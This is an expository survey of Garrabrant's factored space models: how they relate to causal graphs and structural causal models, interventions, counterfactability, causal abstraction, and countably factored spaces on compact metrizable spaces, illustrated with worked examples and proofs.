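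The factor U has the values 0, 1 and 2. X₁ is U itself, and X₂ is 1 if U is greater than 0 and 0 otherwise. Since X₂ is a function of X₁, the model implies that X₂ is independent of itself given X₁. But no graph d-separates a node from itself given another node, because the path from a node to itself has no arrows and only the node itself could block it. In the paper, U can have any distribution that gives all three values positive probability. If U were never 2, for instance, X₂ would also determine X₁, which the model does not imply.

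This example depends entirely on asking whether a node is separated from itself. Normally, d-separation is a relation between disjoint sets of nodes, so with two nodes the only question is whether X₁ and X₂ are independent. They aren't, so the graph X₁ → X₂ is a perfect map in the ordinary sense. D-separation, with a capital D, can also express the self-separation. If we mark X₂ as deterministic, conditioning on X₁ fixes X₂, and no active path leads from X₂ to itself.

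But the general result does not depend on the convention, because the mean example involves only distinct variables. The example's three-coordinate space is a perfect map of X, Y and Z even when the coins are fair, while no causal graph is.

Some of the extra expressiveness comes from allowing the factored space unobserved coordinates while limiting the graph to the observed variables, and has nothing to do with functions. Suppose two neighbouring lawns can each get wet from their own sprinkler or from rain, and nobody records the rain. The lawns are dependent, and each depends on its own sprinkler but not on the other's. A graph on the two lawns and two sprinklers therefore needs an arrow between each sprinkler and its lawn and another between the lawns. The arrow between the lawns must point into the first lawn for the first sprinkler to be independent of the second lawn, and into the second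 lawn for the second sprinkler to be independent of the first lawn. It cannot do both, so no graph on these four variables is a perfect map. A factored space can represent the example with a coordinate for rain, but a graph with a hidden node for rain does just as well.

### One noise variable for each node

Structural causal models give each node a single noise variable instead of one coordinate per row. In the standard definition, which *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) sets out, the equation for a node v is

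X_v = f_v(X_pa(v), U_v).

The basic version has no cycles, and the noise variables are independent of one another, which rules out unmeasured common causes.

Every finite model of this basic kind is already a factored space model. The possible values of the noise variable U_v form the set at index v, so an outcome assigns one noise value to each node. The noise variables are independent exactly when their joint distribution factorizes. *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator* (2026) proves that the equations of a model without cycles have exactly one solution for each choice of noise values, so each X_v is a function on the product. The observation map again lists the values of all the nodes.

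Histories and structural independence therefore apply to structural causal models without change. Mayer restates the main theorem for them, holding the equations fixed and letting the probabilities of the noise values vary. D-separation on the model's graph also gives correct independences but misses some that depend on the equations.

In these models, an ancestor of a node need not come before it in structural time. Let A be a coin toss, let B be the pair of A and a second toss, and let C be a noisy copy of the second toss. The graph is A → B → C. *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator* distinguishes the dependences that a graph permits from those that the equations use, and here the equations use both arrows. Yet the history of C doesn't include A's toss, so A is an ancestor of C but does not come before it. In the space built from the graph alone, A does come before C, because C has a separate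 entry for every value of B and these entries can differ in any way. In the opposite direction, Mayer proves that if every node depends on its noise variable, then a node whose history lies inside another's is an ancestor of that other node.

### Four ways for B to respond to A

In a structural causal model of A → B with binary variables, the noise variable of B may have any number of values, but each value matters only through the response it produces, which is a function from A to B. There are four such functions, since B can always be 0, always be 1, copy A, or reverse A. A general noise variable can give these responses any probabilities that add up to 1, so their distribution has three free parameters.

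The graph construction has only two probabilities to set, one at b₀ and one at b₁. The entries b₀ and b₁ together still select one of the four responses, but they are independent. The construction therefore makes what B would be if A were 0 independent of what B would be if A were 1, which a structural causal model does not require.

The table shows three ways to assign probabilities to the responses. In all of them, B is 1 with probability 0.2 when A is 0 and with probability 0.9 when A is 1:

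| Response | B if A = 0 | B if A = 1 | Most reversals | Graph construction | No reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.1 |
| Copies A | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.7 |
| Reverses A | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.2 |

If "always 1" has probability t, then "reverses A" has 0.2 − t, "copies A" has 0.9 − t, and "always 0" has t − 0.1. Any t between 0.1 and 0.2 is possible, and the construction uses 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18.

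The earlier weather model had no reversals, but the graph construction would add a 4% chance of one, a day on which it rains only if the sky is clear. It would also raise the chance of "rain only if cloudy" from 50% to 54%, and lower the chance of "rain in any case" from 10% to 6% and that of "no rain" from 40% to 36%. The probabilities of the observations would stay the same.

The difference grows quickly with the number of parents. A two-valued node with three two-valued parents has eight rows in its table and 2⁸ = 256 possible responses, so a general noise variable has 255 free parameters, compared with eight in the construction.

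Garrabrant and colleagues say that independent factors fit the principle of independent mechanisms, a common idea in causal modelling. That principle usually concerns the mechanisms of different variables. It supports making the noise of A independent of the noise of B, but gives little reason to split the mechanism of B into independent parts.

The split has the mathematical advantage that the map from noise distributions to observable distributions can be one-to-one. A general model of A and B has four free parameters, while the distribution of A and B has three, so different noise distributions can produce the same observations. The split model also has three. Both kinds of model produce the same set of observable distributions, so they imply the same independences among the nodes, but they differ on unobserved variables such as "B if A were 0".

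### Can data tell the difference?

Data on A and B alone cannot distinguish between the columns of the table, however large the sample, because each case reveals B for only one value of A. Even an experiment that sets A at random yields only the numbers 0.2 and 0.9, which fit every column.

The difference matters for questions about individual cases. Let A be a treatment and B recovery. Among patients who recovered with treatment, the share who would also have recovered without it is t/0.9, which ranges from 11% to 22%. Under the construction it is exactly 20%, the same as the recovery rate of untreated patients. Recovery with the treatment would then be no evidence about whether the patient would have recovered without it, which is hard to believe if some patients are healthier than others.

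Measuring a further variable can provide a test. Suppose that half of the patients are frail and half are robust, that this was settled before a randomized treatment, and that the recovery rates are as follows:

| | Untreated | Treated |
|---|---|---|
| Frail | 0% | 80% |
| Robust | 40% | 100% |
| All patients | 20% | 90% |

No frail patient recovers without treatment, and every robust patient recovers with it, so no patient recovers only without treatment. The construction's figure of 2% for this type is therefore wrong. The 40% of robust patients who recover untreated would also recover with treatment, so 20% of all patients recover either way, instead of 18%.

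This example is conclusive because the rates are zero and 100%. With less extreme rates, the new variable would narrow the range of t, but the same question would remain within each group. Another way to learn both responses is to observe the same case with A set to 0 and then to 1. This requires assuming that the way the case responds to A doesn't change in between, which is more plausible for a light switch than for a patient.

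The construction also depends on which parents the graph includes. If we add frailty as a second parent of B, "B if A were 0" and "B if A were 1" both depend on the frailty coordinate, so their histories overlap. In the space for A → B alone, they were structurally independent. Leaving a cause out of the graph thus introduces an independence that the fuller graph does not imply. To avoid assuming this independence, we can merge b₀ and b₁ into a single coordinate with four values, one for each way B can respond to A. The resulting space has the same eight outcomes as before.

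### From overlapping factors back to graphs

In *From Finite Factors to Bayes Nets*, J Bostock (2024) tried to go from factors to graphs. Bostock drew the histories of three variables as a Venn diagram and recorded which regions contain at least one factor. Factors that only one variable uses don't affect the comparison, which leaves a region for each pair and one for all three. Each of these four regions is either empty or not, so there are 16 diagrams. Graphs on three nodes fall into 11 classes, each implying its own set of independences.

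Bostock hoped to match each diagram with one graph, but a single distribution can fit several graphs. For example, temperatures in Fahrenheit, Celsius and kelvin all depend on a single factor, the actual temperature. Any one of them determines the other two, so the distribution fits a chain with any of the three in the middle. Bostock therefore matched each diagram with a set of graphs that a single distribution can satisfy at once. The 16 diagrams give 15 sets, because two diagrams lead to the same set. In both of these diagrams, every pair of variables shares a factor that the third lacks, and the diagrams differ only in whether all three variables also share a factor.

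In the comments on *From Finite Factors to Bayes Nets*, a reader questioned a step that Bostock called "arrow forgetting", which says that a distribution that fits A → B ← C also fits the chain A → B → C. This is false in general. For example, if A and C are separate coin tosses and B records whether they match, A and C are independent, but given B each determines the other. Bostock replied that the post relied on a much stronger assumption than it had seemed at the time of writing. The assumption is that each variable is the finest one possible with its set of factors, so that its value determines every factor in its history.

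Under that assumption, the count of 15 is easy to confirm. X and Y are independent given Z exactly when Z's history contains every factor they share, which means that the region for X and Y alone is empty. They are independent without conditioning exactly when the region for all three variables is also empty. Each of the four shared regions can be empty or not, which gives 16 combinations. If all three regions for exactly two variables are nonempty, there are no independences, whether or not the region for all three variables is empty, so two combinations give the same pattern. The others all give different patterns, which leaves 15.

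Bostock's sequel, *Finite Factored Sets to Bayes Nets Part 2* (GreaterWrong, 3 February 2024), defines maps in both directions between diagrams and sets of graphs for any number of variables. A shared factor is compatible with a graph if, among the variables that use the factor, there is one from which arrows lead to all the others without passing through any variable outside the group. One map takes a diagram to the set of graphs compatible with all its factors, and the other takes a set of graphs to the diagram of factors compatible with all of them. The maps undo each other only for some diagrams and some sets of graphs. A computer enumeration found 15 such pairs for three variables and 1,218 for four, for which the first post had estimated 1,617.

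The assumption excludes most Bayesian networks. In the space for A → B, B has two values while its history has eight combinations of entries, so B can't determine them all. In the space for the chain A → B → C, A and B share only the factor a, which C also uses, so Bostock's rule would make A and B independent given C. But in the chain they are usually dependent given C. If we build a factored space from the chain and then apply Bostock's map, we don't get the chain back.

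Bostock recognised a version of the problem in three thermometers with independent errors. They share one factor, the true temperature, but the third reading is still informative about the first when the second is known. Bostock attributed this partly to finite factored sets handling the loss of information badly, but conditional histories handle the case correctly. Given the second reading, the possible values of the true temperature depend on that thermometer's error, unless the reading is so extreme that it determines both. The conditional histories of the other two readings then both contain these two coordinates, so they overlap, and the readings are dependent. The diagrams miss this because they record only unconditional histories, and which coordinates become linked by conditioning on a reading depends on the function that produces it.

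## Interventions and variables at different levels of abstraction

Structural independence and structural time describe what we can learn by observing, but not what happens when somebody changes something. In the weather example, it rains on 35% of all days and on 71% of the days when the pavement is wet. If somebody hoses down the pavement every morning, the pavement is always wet, but it still rains on only 35% of days. Pearl writes the 71% probability as P(rain | wet) and the 35% probability under hosing as P(rain | do(wet)). His do-operator is the standard way to express an intervention, and the 2024 paper on factored space models doesn't define a counterpart to it.

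In 2022, Chris van Merwijk asked about a counterpart to the do-operator for factored sets. One of the two comments on GreaterWrong was that factored sets can't have one, because an intervention takes us to causally impossible worlds, where a variable has a value that its causes would not have given it, and a factored set contains only possible worlds. Whether this is right depends on which outcomes the space contains.

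### Setting a node of a graph

In the space that Garrabrant and colleagues build from the weather graph, the pavement has two coordinates, one for its state on rainy days and one for its state on dry days. To make the pavement wet whatever the weather, we set both to "wet" and leave the other coordinates unchanged.

In general, to set a node v to the value x*, we replace the entry at every index that belongs to v with x*. The entries for the other nodes are still independent, so their probabilities multiply as before:

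P(x | do(v = x*)) = ∏ P(x_u | x_pa(u)), with u running over all nodes except v,

if x_v = x*, and zero otherwise. This is the truncated product of ordinary causal inference, which is the usual formula for the graph without the term for v. For the pavement, the remaining terms are P(cloud) · P(rain | cloud), which give a 35% chance of rain.

The space already contains days on which the pavement would be wet in any case, with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so we don't need impossible worlds here. Because the coordinates are independent, intervening on the pavement by fixing its two entries has the same effect as conditioning on "wet in any case" rather than on "wet". If "wet in any case" had probability zero, we couldn't condition on it, but we could still fix the entries.

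The reply to van Merwijk does hold for other spaces. If the lamp is lit exactly when its switch is on, no outcome has the switch on and the lamp dark. Adding a coordinate for whether the bulb is burnt out creates such an outcome, but there is still no outcome with the switch off and the lamp lit.

We also need to know which coordinates belong to the pavement. Its history contains its own two coordinates and those of cloud and rain, so we can find its own by removing the histories of cloud and rain. This works only because the graph includes just a few variables. In a factored space, the pavement's response to dry weather is also a variable, and it comes strictly before the pavement's wetness. If we remove the histories of all such earlier variables, no coordinates are left. The do-operator therefore depends on the graph and can't be recovered from the coordinates alone.

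### Counterfactability

Garrabrant's own approach to counterfactuals uses counterfactable variables, whose values determine every coordinate in their history, and doesn't need a list of nodes. Cloud is counterfactable, but wet pavement isn't, because knowing that the pavement is wet doesn't determine the weather.

The condition is strict, so Garrabrant also defined a relative version. Let U_H(X) be the list of background variables in the history of X. Then X is counterfactable relative to W if U_H(X) and W are structurally independent given X. This means that once we know the value of X, the background variables that determine it must give no further information about W.

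In November 2022 he returned to the idea in the post "Counterfactability" and applied it to single events. Let H be the history of an event E. E is counterfactable relative to W if U_H and W have disjoint histories given E. To find what W would have been in an outcome ω if E had happened, we pick any outcome in E, copy its H-entries into ω, and read off W.

The answer does not depend on which outcome we pick. Suppose two choices turn ω into ω¹ and ω². Both lie in E, since the H-entries alone determine whether an outcome is in E. They can differ only at indices in H whose entries vary within E, and every such index is in the history of U_H given E. W's history given E contains none of these indices. So ω¹ and ω² have the same entries at every index that W depends on within E, and W has the same value in both.

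We can test the definition on the two coins, their mean Y, and its noisy copy Z = Y + N. Let R be a reading of the first coin that is wrong 10% of the time, with a separate coordinate for the errors.

| Value we set for Y | Coins that give it | Z afterwards | Chance that R = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00 | N | 10% |
| ½ | 01 or 10 | ½ + N | 10% for 01, 90% for 10 |
| 1 | 11 | 1 + N | 90% |

The coins and Z are structurally independent given Y, so Y is counterfactable relative to Z. But R depends on the first coin, which determines the second when the mean is ½, so R's history contains both coins as well as the error. Y is therefore not counterfactable relative to R. The version of the test for events is more precise, since only the event Y = ½ fails it.

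If an event is counterfactable relative to W, conditioning on it and bringing it about give W the same distribution. Garrabrant used this to compare evidential decision theory, which rates an action by the results expected given that one takes it, with causal decision theory, which rates an action by the results that taking it would bring about. The two theories must agree when every available action is counterfactable relative to what the agent values.

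For events that aren't counterfactable, Garrabrant proposed bringing about a smaller event that is. One way to choose it is to draw all the entries in the original event's history at random from their distribution given that event. For the wet pavement, this redraws the weather too, and rain gets a probability of 71%, as with conditioning. If the space comes from a graph, one can instead choose the event that the node has the desired value whatever values its parents have, which gives 35%. Garrabrant thought neither rule was right in general. When two people with similar minds face the same decision, they share only part of their reasoning, and he expected the right choice of event to depend on how the decision comes about.

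A commenter objected that almost everything on Earth could have influenced a real event, so a counterfactable event would have to specify nearly the whole state of the world at some moment. Garrabrant answered that we can condition on what has already happened, which makes histories much smaller, and use a coarse model of the world. He also suggested treating counterfactability as a matter of degree, which the definition does not do.

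### When a mean has no definite effect

Interventions on macro-variables are difficult because an instruction like "set the mean to ½" is incomplete. Its effect on the reading R depends on how somebody carries it out. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) argues that this is normal for the macro-variables people talk about in everyday life, and that for many of them even a weak consistency condition may be hard to find.

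Its example has two pairs of variables, (X₁, X₂) and (Y₁, Y₂), in which X₁ influences Y₁ and Y₂ influences X₂. If we average each pair, changing the mean of the Xs through X₁ affects the mean of the Ys, but changing it through X₂ doesn't. Likewise, changing the mean of the Ys through Y₂ affects the mean of the Xs, but changing it through Y₁ doesn't. Whether one mean causes the other therefore depends on which component we change.

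In a factored space, suppose Y₁ is X₁ plus noise and X₂ is Y₂ plus separate noise. The mean of X₁ and X₂ and the mean of Y₁ and Y₂ then both have X₁ and Y₂ in their histories, and each also has a noise term that the other lacks. So neither mean comes before the other in structural time. This result is sensible, but it doesn't determine what would happen if we changed one of the means.

### A separate model for each level

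The main alternative is causal abstraction, which uses one structural causal model for the details, another for the summary, and a map between them. In 2017, Rubenstein and colleagues proposed a condition for such a pair, called an exact transformation. Beckers and Halpern restated and then tightened this condition in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018).

An exact transformation has two maps. The first, τ, sends each state of the low-level model to a state of the high-level model. The second, κ, sends each intervention that the low-level model allows to a high-level intervention. For every allowed intervention i, the maps must satisfy

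P_H under κ(i) = τ(P_L under i),

where P_L and P_H are the distributions of the two models, and τ applied to a distribution adds up the probabilities of the low-level states that share a summary. We must get the same answer whether we intervene first and summarise afterwards, or summarise first and then intervene.

In the mean example, the low-level model contains the two coins and Z = (X₁ + X₂)/2 + N. The high-level model contains Y, which has the distribution of the coins' mean, and Z = Y + N. The map τ sends (x₁, x₂, z) to ((x₁ + x₂)/2, z). Setting the coins to 01 or 10 corresponds to setting Y to ½. Z is then ½ + N in both models, so the condition holds. It also holds for the other coin values, for setting Z, and for setting all the variables at once.

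If we set only the first coin to 1, the mean is ½ or 1, depending on the second coin. No setting of Y has that effect, so we have to disallow such interventions to keep the abstraction.

Rubenstein and colleagues had a more general example with averages. Suppose each of m effects is a weighted sum of n causes plus noise, and each cause's weights add up to the same total a over all the effects. Then

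mean effect = (an/m) · mean cause + mean noise.

Because the totals are equal, it doesn't matter which causes we raise to increase their mean. If R were equal to the first coin, the totals would be 1 for the first coin and 0 for the second, and the formula would fail.

Beckers and Halpern objected that exact transformations can relate models with nothing in common. If neither model allows any intervention, and each has only one state with positive probability, each is an exact transformation of the other. They therefore required a suitable high-level distribution to exist for every low-level distribution, but even this was too weak. In one of their examples, X₂ copies X₁ in the first model, while the two variables are unrelated in the second. If the first model allows only interventions on X₁, and the second allows only interventions that set both variables to the same value, each model still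 counts as a transformation of the other.

The fault in that example is κ, which maps an intervention on one variable to an intervention on two, although τ leaves every state unchanged. Beckers and Halpern solved this by deriving κ from τ. A low-level intervention corresponds to a high-level one only if τ maps the states compatible with the first onto exactly the states compatible with the second. They also required every high-level state to summarise some low-level state, so that the high-level model can't contain extra detail. The result is a τ-abstraction. It is strong if every high-level intervention has a low-level counterpart, and constructive if, in addition, each macro-variable summarises its own separate group of low-level variables. The model of the coins' mean is a constructive τ-abstraction.

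Strong abstraction can be too strict a requirement. In one example, the low-level variables are the velocity, height and mass of an object, and the high-level variables are its kinetic and potential energy. Setting the mass alone still leaves every pair of positive energies possible, so the derived κ maps it to the empty intervention. Yet changing an object's mass while its velocity and height stay the same changes both energies. The abstraction works only if we allow velocity, height and mass to be set together but not the mass alone.

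*Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) points out that lists of allowed interventions are unusual elsewhere in causal inference, because a structural causal model normally defines every intervention on its variables. Fabio Massimo Zennaro reviewed the competing definitions of abstraction in 2022. Some later work no longer requires perfect agreement and instead measures the mismatch between the two routes, which *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) calls the abstraction error.

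### Interventions with more than one meaning

None of these definitions lets us set the mean to ½ if the model also has to predict R. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) calls the missing requirement the abstract invariance condition. Under this condition, two low-level values can share a summary only if they have the same downstream effects at the high level for every value of the noise.

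For a summary of background variables, this test of whether an intervention is well defined is the same as Garrabrant's relative counterfactability. Suppose W depends on the coins and on separate noise. If 01 and 10 always have the same effect on W, then given Y = ½, W depends only on the noise, so its history is disjoint from that of the coins. Conversely, if the histories are disjoint, the argument about ω¹ and ω² shows that switching between 01 and 10 never changes W.

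They differ more in what to do when the test fails. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) requires the modeller to give, for each high-level intervention, a probability distribution over the low-level interventions people use to carry it out. Replacing LDL and HDL with total cholesterol may cause little error if doctors change the total only through a few diets with similar effects on LDL and HDL, but it may cause more if they allow any diet. In the coin example, R = 1 has probability 90% if somebody always uses 10 to set the mean to ½, and 50% if they choose between 01 and 10 by a fair toss.

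Xia and Bareinboim offer a default for this distribution. In their projected abstractions, the probability of each matching low-level intervention is proportional to how often its value occurs without intervention, given the variable's parents. Suppose the first coin shows 1 with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.3. Then 01 has probability 0.12 and 10 has probability 0.42, so an intervention that sets the mean to ½ uses 10 about 78% of the time. R is then 1 with probability 72%.

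Their own example shows the role of the parents more clearly. Two insurance companies each sell three plans. Two of the plans are cheap, and one of these pays 90% of claims while the other pays 10%. The first company sells the better cheap plan four times as often as the worse one, and the second company does the reverse. Giving a cheap plan to a customer of the first company leads to payment with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%, compared with 26% for a customer of the second. In the detailed model, the company affects payment only through the plan. After we merge the two cheap plans, the company also affects payment directly, so the high-level graph needs an extra arrow from company to payment.

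Xia and Bareinboim prove that, with such arrows added, an algorithm can use a complete low-level model to build a high-level model that gives the same answer to every high-level question about observations, interventions or counterfactuals. When the low-level model is unknown, one can still use the corrected graph to determine which of these questions are answerable from the available data.

This default resembles Garrabrant's first rule for events that aren't counterfactable, and both give 72% for the mean of the coins. But Garrabrant's rule redraws the event's whole history, including its causes, while Xia and Bareinboim's rule leaves the causes as they are. For wet pavement, which isn't a summary of anything, Xia and Bareinboim's rule reduces to Pearl's do-operator and gives a 35% chance of rain.

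With a default of this kind, the effect of a macro-variable depends on the usual mixture of its underlying states, which can change for reasons unrelated to that effect. If we change the second coin's bias from 0.3 to 0.6, 01 and 10 become equally likely, and the chance that R = 1 after setting the mean to ½ falls from 72% to 50%, even though R depends only on the first coin and its mechanism is unchanged. Such a high-level model describes what to expect while the usual mixture persists. It may mislead somebody who wants to change the mixture, such as a regulator who bans the worse insurance plan.

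*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) objects more broadly that definitions of abstraction have relied on intuitions about which models resemble each other. It proposes judging the definitions instead by whether the resulting model correctly predicts the effects of actions. It shows that, by this standard, a τ-abstraction can turn a valid model into an invalid one, and existing definitions may rule out changes that would make an invalid model valid. Applying the standard requires specifying which real actions count as which interventions, which "set the mean to ½" also leaves unspecified.

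Two papers extend the framework in other directions. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) lets an intervention that fixes a low-level variable correspond to a change in a high-level mechanism instead of a fixed high-level value. Analogously, setting the first coin to 1 could be represented as giving Y a new distribution whose only values are ½ and 1. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) tests a high-level intervention by sampling low-level interventions that match it and averaging over them. It also changes parts of the system that the summary ignores and counts any resulting shift in the high-level output as an error.

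The outcome of such tests depends on what we average. Suppose a high-level model predicts that R = 1 with probability 50% when the mean is ½. Its prediction is exactly right if we average the results for 01 and 10 before comparing, but wrong by 40 percentage points each time if we compare them separately.

### One space or two models

Causal abstraction can't easily express independences that involve both levels at once. For example, the mean is independent of its noisy copy given the coins, but the coins and their mean are in separate models. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that causal abstraction separates models from maps because no causal graph can be a perfect map of variables from both levels. A factored space contains all three variables, so it can express this independence directly.

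Factored spaces can also represent summaries that overlap. Beckers and Halpern describe a 100 by 100 grid of black or white pixels, with one macro-variable for the number of black pixels in the upper half and another for the number in the left half. The halves share a quadrant of 2,500 pixels, so the counts can't differ by more than 2,500. We therefore can't set one count without restricting the other, and the two counts don't form a strong abstraction. In a factored space with one coordinate per pixel, each count has a history of 5,000 coordinates, and the two histories share 2,500. Given the number of black pixels in the shared quadrant, the histories are disjoint, so the counts are structurally independent.

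Causal abstraction is better suited than factored space models to predicting what an action would do. Its models can contain a switch and a lamp as separate variables even if the lamp never fails, so unscrewing the bulb is an intervention on the lamp alone. A factored space without a coordinate for faults can't express that intervention.

Abstraction can also be approximate. Suppose the reading R shows 1 with probability 51% when the first coin is 1 and 49% when it is 0. A high-level model that predicts 50% when the mean is ½ is off by at most one percentage point, which is good enough for most purposes. But Y still isn't counterfactable relative to R, because the histories overlap however weak the dependence is.

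The two approaches can be combined. A finite acyclic structural causal model is a factored space, so we can treat its macro-variables as functions on that space and use relative counterfactability to determine which of them we can set without ambiguity. The equations of the low-level model then determine the effects. We still have to choose between 01 and 10 when the choice matters, because neither the coordinates nor the equations specify which to use.

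### The uses Garrabrant and colleagues hope for

Garrabrant and colleagues mention three applications. The first is interpreting neural networks, where a concept may be a function of many internal quantities. They also hope to understand two kinds of system: those that reason about themselves, such as language models that assess their own thinking, and agents best described by their goals or by their models of their actions' consequences. Garrabrant explained on AXRP why self-reference might need several levels of description. A person who reads a prediction of their own behaviour can't simulate every step of their own thinking, because the simulation would be part of that thinking, but their thinking can include a coarse fact about what they will do.

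The 2024 paper doesn't carry out any of these applications and explicitly leaves interpretability undeveloped. No post title in GreaterWrong's list on finite factored sets reports such an application either, but this is weak evidence because the newest post listed is from February 2024. Causal abstraction is more developed. Researchers already use it to interpret neural networks, as Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge, and *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) extends it to high-level variables that are spread over many low-level ones.

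## Infinitely many factors on compact spaces

Every theorem so far has assumed finitely many coordinates. Garrabrant's reason to doubt that the main theorem holds without this assumption was an example on the space of all sets of natural numbers, with one factor per number. The example uses two questions about a set, whether it is empty and whether it contains every number.

Both questions depend on every factor. If we don't check whether 7 is in the set, for instance, we can't tell the empty set from {7}, or the set of all numbers from the set that lacks only 7. The two questions therefore have the same history and shouldn't count as orthogonal.

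Yet they are independent under every factorizing distribution. Let pₙ be the probability that the number n is in the set, and write ∅ for the empty set and ℕ for the set of all numbers. Then

P(∅) · P(ℕ) = ∏ (1 − pₙ) · ∏ pₙ = ∏ pₙ(1 − pₙ).

Each term pₙ(1 − pₙ) is at most ¼, so the infinite product is zero. At least one of the two questions is therefore certain to have the answer "no", and a question whose answer is certain is independent of everything.

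With ten numbers and fair coins, the empty set and the set of all ten each have a probability of 1 in 1,024. If the questions were independent, both answers would be "yes" about once in a million trials. Both can never be "yes", so the questions are dependent. Each further number weakens the dependence, and with infinitely many numbers it disappears. Completeness then fails, because the questions are independent whatever the coins' odds but have the same history.

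Daniel Filan suggested on AXRP that one might allow only measurable variables, those whose events have well-defined probabilities. Garrabrant answered that this wouldn't be enough (both of his questions are measurable), but he thought some other limit on the shape of the partitions might work.

### Three candidate definitions

Another problem is that some variables, such as whether the set is finite, have no smallest sufficient set of factors and so no history. Garrabrant considered three ways around this:

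- Do without histories, and call X and Y orthogonal if some set of factors that generates X is disjoint from some set that generates Y.
- Define the history of X as the intersection of all the sets that generate it, even if the intersection doesn't generate X.
- Merge the factors into finitely many groups, treat each group as one factor, and call X and Y orthogonal given Z if some merger makes them so.

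Using intersections makes "is the set finite?" orthogonal to itself. Garrabrant saw a possible merit in this because, by Kolmogorov's zero-one law, an event that doesn't depend on any finite number of independent sources has probability zero or one, so the question behaves like a constant. But he told AXRP that he disliked the definition.

He was most hopeful about merging, because he conjectured that it alone could satisfy the five rules that structural independence obeys in the finite case. The first definition does break one of these rules, contraction. Suppose we add a factor M whose value can be any natural number, and let L be the list of which numbers from 1 to M are in the set. Whether the set is finite is orthogonal to M. Given M = m, finiteness is also orthogonal to L, because finiteness depends only on which numbers above m are in the set, while L depends only on the numbers up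 to m. By contraction, finiteness should then be orthogonal to M and L together. But computing M and L together takes every factor, which leaves none for determining whether the set is finite.

Merging avoids this failure because a single merger has to work for every value of M. Some group must contain infinitely many numbers, and whether the set is finite depends on that group. Once m reaches the group's smallest number, L depends on that group too. Whether the set is finite is then not orthogonal to L given M, so contraction doesn't apply.

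The theorem fails under all three definitions. Whether a set is empty and whether it contains everything both depend on every factor and on every group of merged factors, so each definition makes these two questions non-orthogonal, even though they are always independent. The remaining option is to restrict which variables we may ask about.

### Compact spaces and permitted variables

Diffractor's *Countably Factored Spaces* takes this option with tools from topology, the study of nearness and limits. A space is metrizable if some distance function determines which sequences converge in it. Such a space is compact if every sequence has a subsequence that converges to a point of the space. The interval from 0 to 1, including its endpoints, is compact, and so is every finite set. The real line isn't, because no subsequence of 1, 2, 3, … converges.

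The sets of natural numbers also form a compact metrizable space. In this space, a sequence of sets converges if each number is eventually in every set or eventually in none. For example, {1}, {2}, {3}, … converges to the empty set, because each number is in at most one of these sets.

A subset of a space is closed if it contains the limits of all its convergent sequences, and open if the points outside it form a closed set. Turning each part of a partition into a single point gives a new space, called the quotient. A set of these points is open if the corresponding parts together form an open set in the original space. Diffractor permits a partition only if its quotient is Hausdorff, meaning any two of its points lie in open sets that don't overlap.

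The permitted variables are the continuous functions from the space to another compact metrizable space. Diffractor relies on a theorem that a Hausdorff quotient of a compact metrizable space is compact and metrizable. A countably factored space is a compact metrizable space with a set of permitted partitions as its factors, such that any choice of one part from each factor picks out exactly one point. We may condition only on closed sets, because a closed subset of a compact metrizable space is compact and metrizable. Every part of a permitted partition is closed, so we can always condition on the value of a permitted variable.

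These rules exclude both of Garrabrant's questions. The quotient for "is the set empty?" has two points, one for the empty set and one for all other sets. To separate them, {∅} would have to be open, but it isn't, because the nonempty sets {1}, {2}, {3}, … converge to ∅. The other question is excluded in the same way, because the sets ℕ∖{1}, ℕ∖{2}, ℕ∖{3}, … converge to ℕ. "Is the set finite?" is also excluded, because the finite sets {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3}, … converge to ℕ.

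The topology also limits the possible factorizations. Without its topology, an interval is just a set with as many points as a square, so it has a factorization with two factors. But Diffractor proved that in a countably factored space the correspondence between outcomes and lists of coordinates is continuous in both directions, so the space must have the same topology as the product of its factors. No product of two nontrivial spaces has the topology of an interval, so an interval's only factorization has a single factor.

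### Why histories exist again

In the finite case, a smallest generating set exists because the intersection of any two generating sets also generates. Diffractor extended this to infinite intersections by taking limits. Let E be a closed event, and let J₁ ⊇ J₂ ⊇ J₃ ⊇ … be index sets with intersection J, each of which generates X given E. For any outcomes s and t in E, let ωₙ have the entries of s at the indices in Jₙ and those of t elsewhere. Since Jₙ generates X given E, ωₙ lies in E and has the same value of X as s.

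At each index in J, ωₙ has the entry of s. Any other index eventually drops out of Jₙ, and from then on ωₙ has the entry of t there. So, as n grows, ωₙ converges to the outcome with the J-entries of s and the remaining entries of t. The outcomes in E with a given value of X form a closed set, so this limit is in E and has the same value of X as s. Therefore J generates X given E.

Given an arbitrary collection of generating sets, for each index outside their intersection we choose one set in the collection that omits it. There are only countably many indices, so we can intersect the chosen sets one after another and apply the same argument.

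For the question "is the set finite?", the limit can fall outside the part. Let s be the set of even numbers, t the empty set, and let Jₙ consist of the numbers from n upwards. Then ωₙ is the set of even numbers from n upwards, which is infinite for every n. But these sets converge to the empty set, which is finite.

Diffractor proved that unions of generating sets also generate, and found a new proof of the chain rule for histories because Garrabrant's proof used partitions that the new rules forbid. Diffractor then derived the semigraphoid rules from these two results. The post contains proofs only where the finite argument needs changing, and Diffractor asserts that everything else carries over.

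### Countably many factors and continuous time

A compact metrizable space can have at most countably many factors with more than one part. In a metrizable space, every open set around a point contains one of the balls of radius 1, ½, ⅓ and so on around that point. In a product, each of these balls contains a smaller open set around the point that restricts only finitely many coordinates, so these smaller sets together restrict only countably many. If there were uncountably many factors, the smaller sets would leave some coordinate unrestricted. An open set around the point that restricts that coordinate would then contain none of the balls, which contradicts metrizability.

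Countably many factors are still enough for a version of the continuous time that Garrabrant wanted for physics. According to a comment on *Countably Factored Spaces*, one can always specify a time strictly between two others. For example, suppose there is one coin for each rational number, and for any real number t, let X_t be the results of all the coins numbered below t. If t is less than u, some rational numbers lie between them, so the history of X_t is strictly contained in that of X_u. For any time s between t and u, the history of X_s lies strictly between those two. The space therefore has uncountably many ordered times from only countably many coins.

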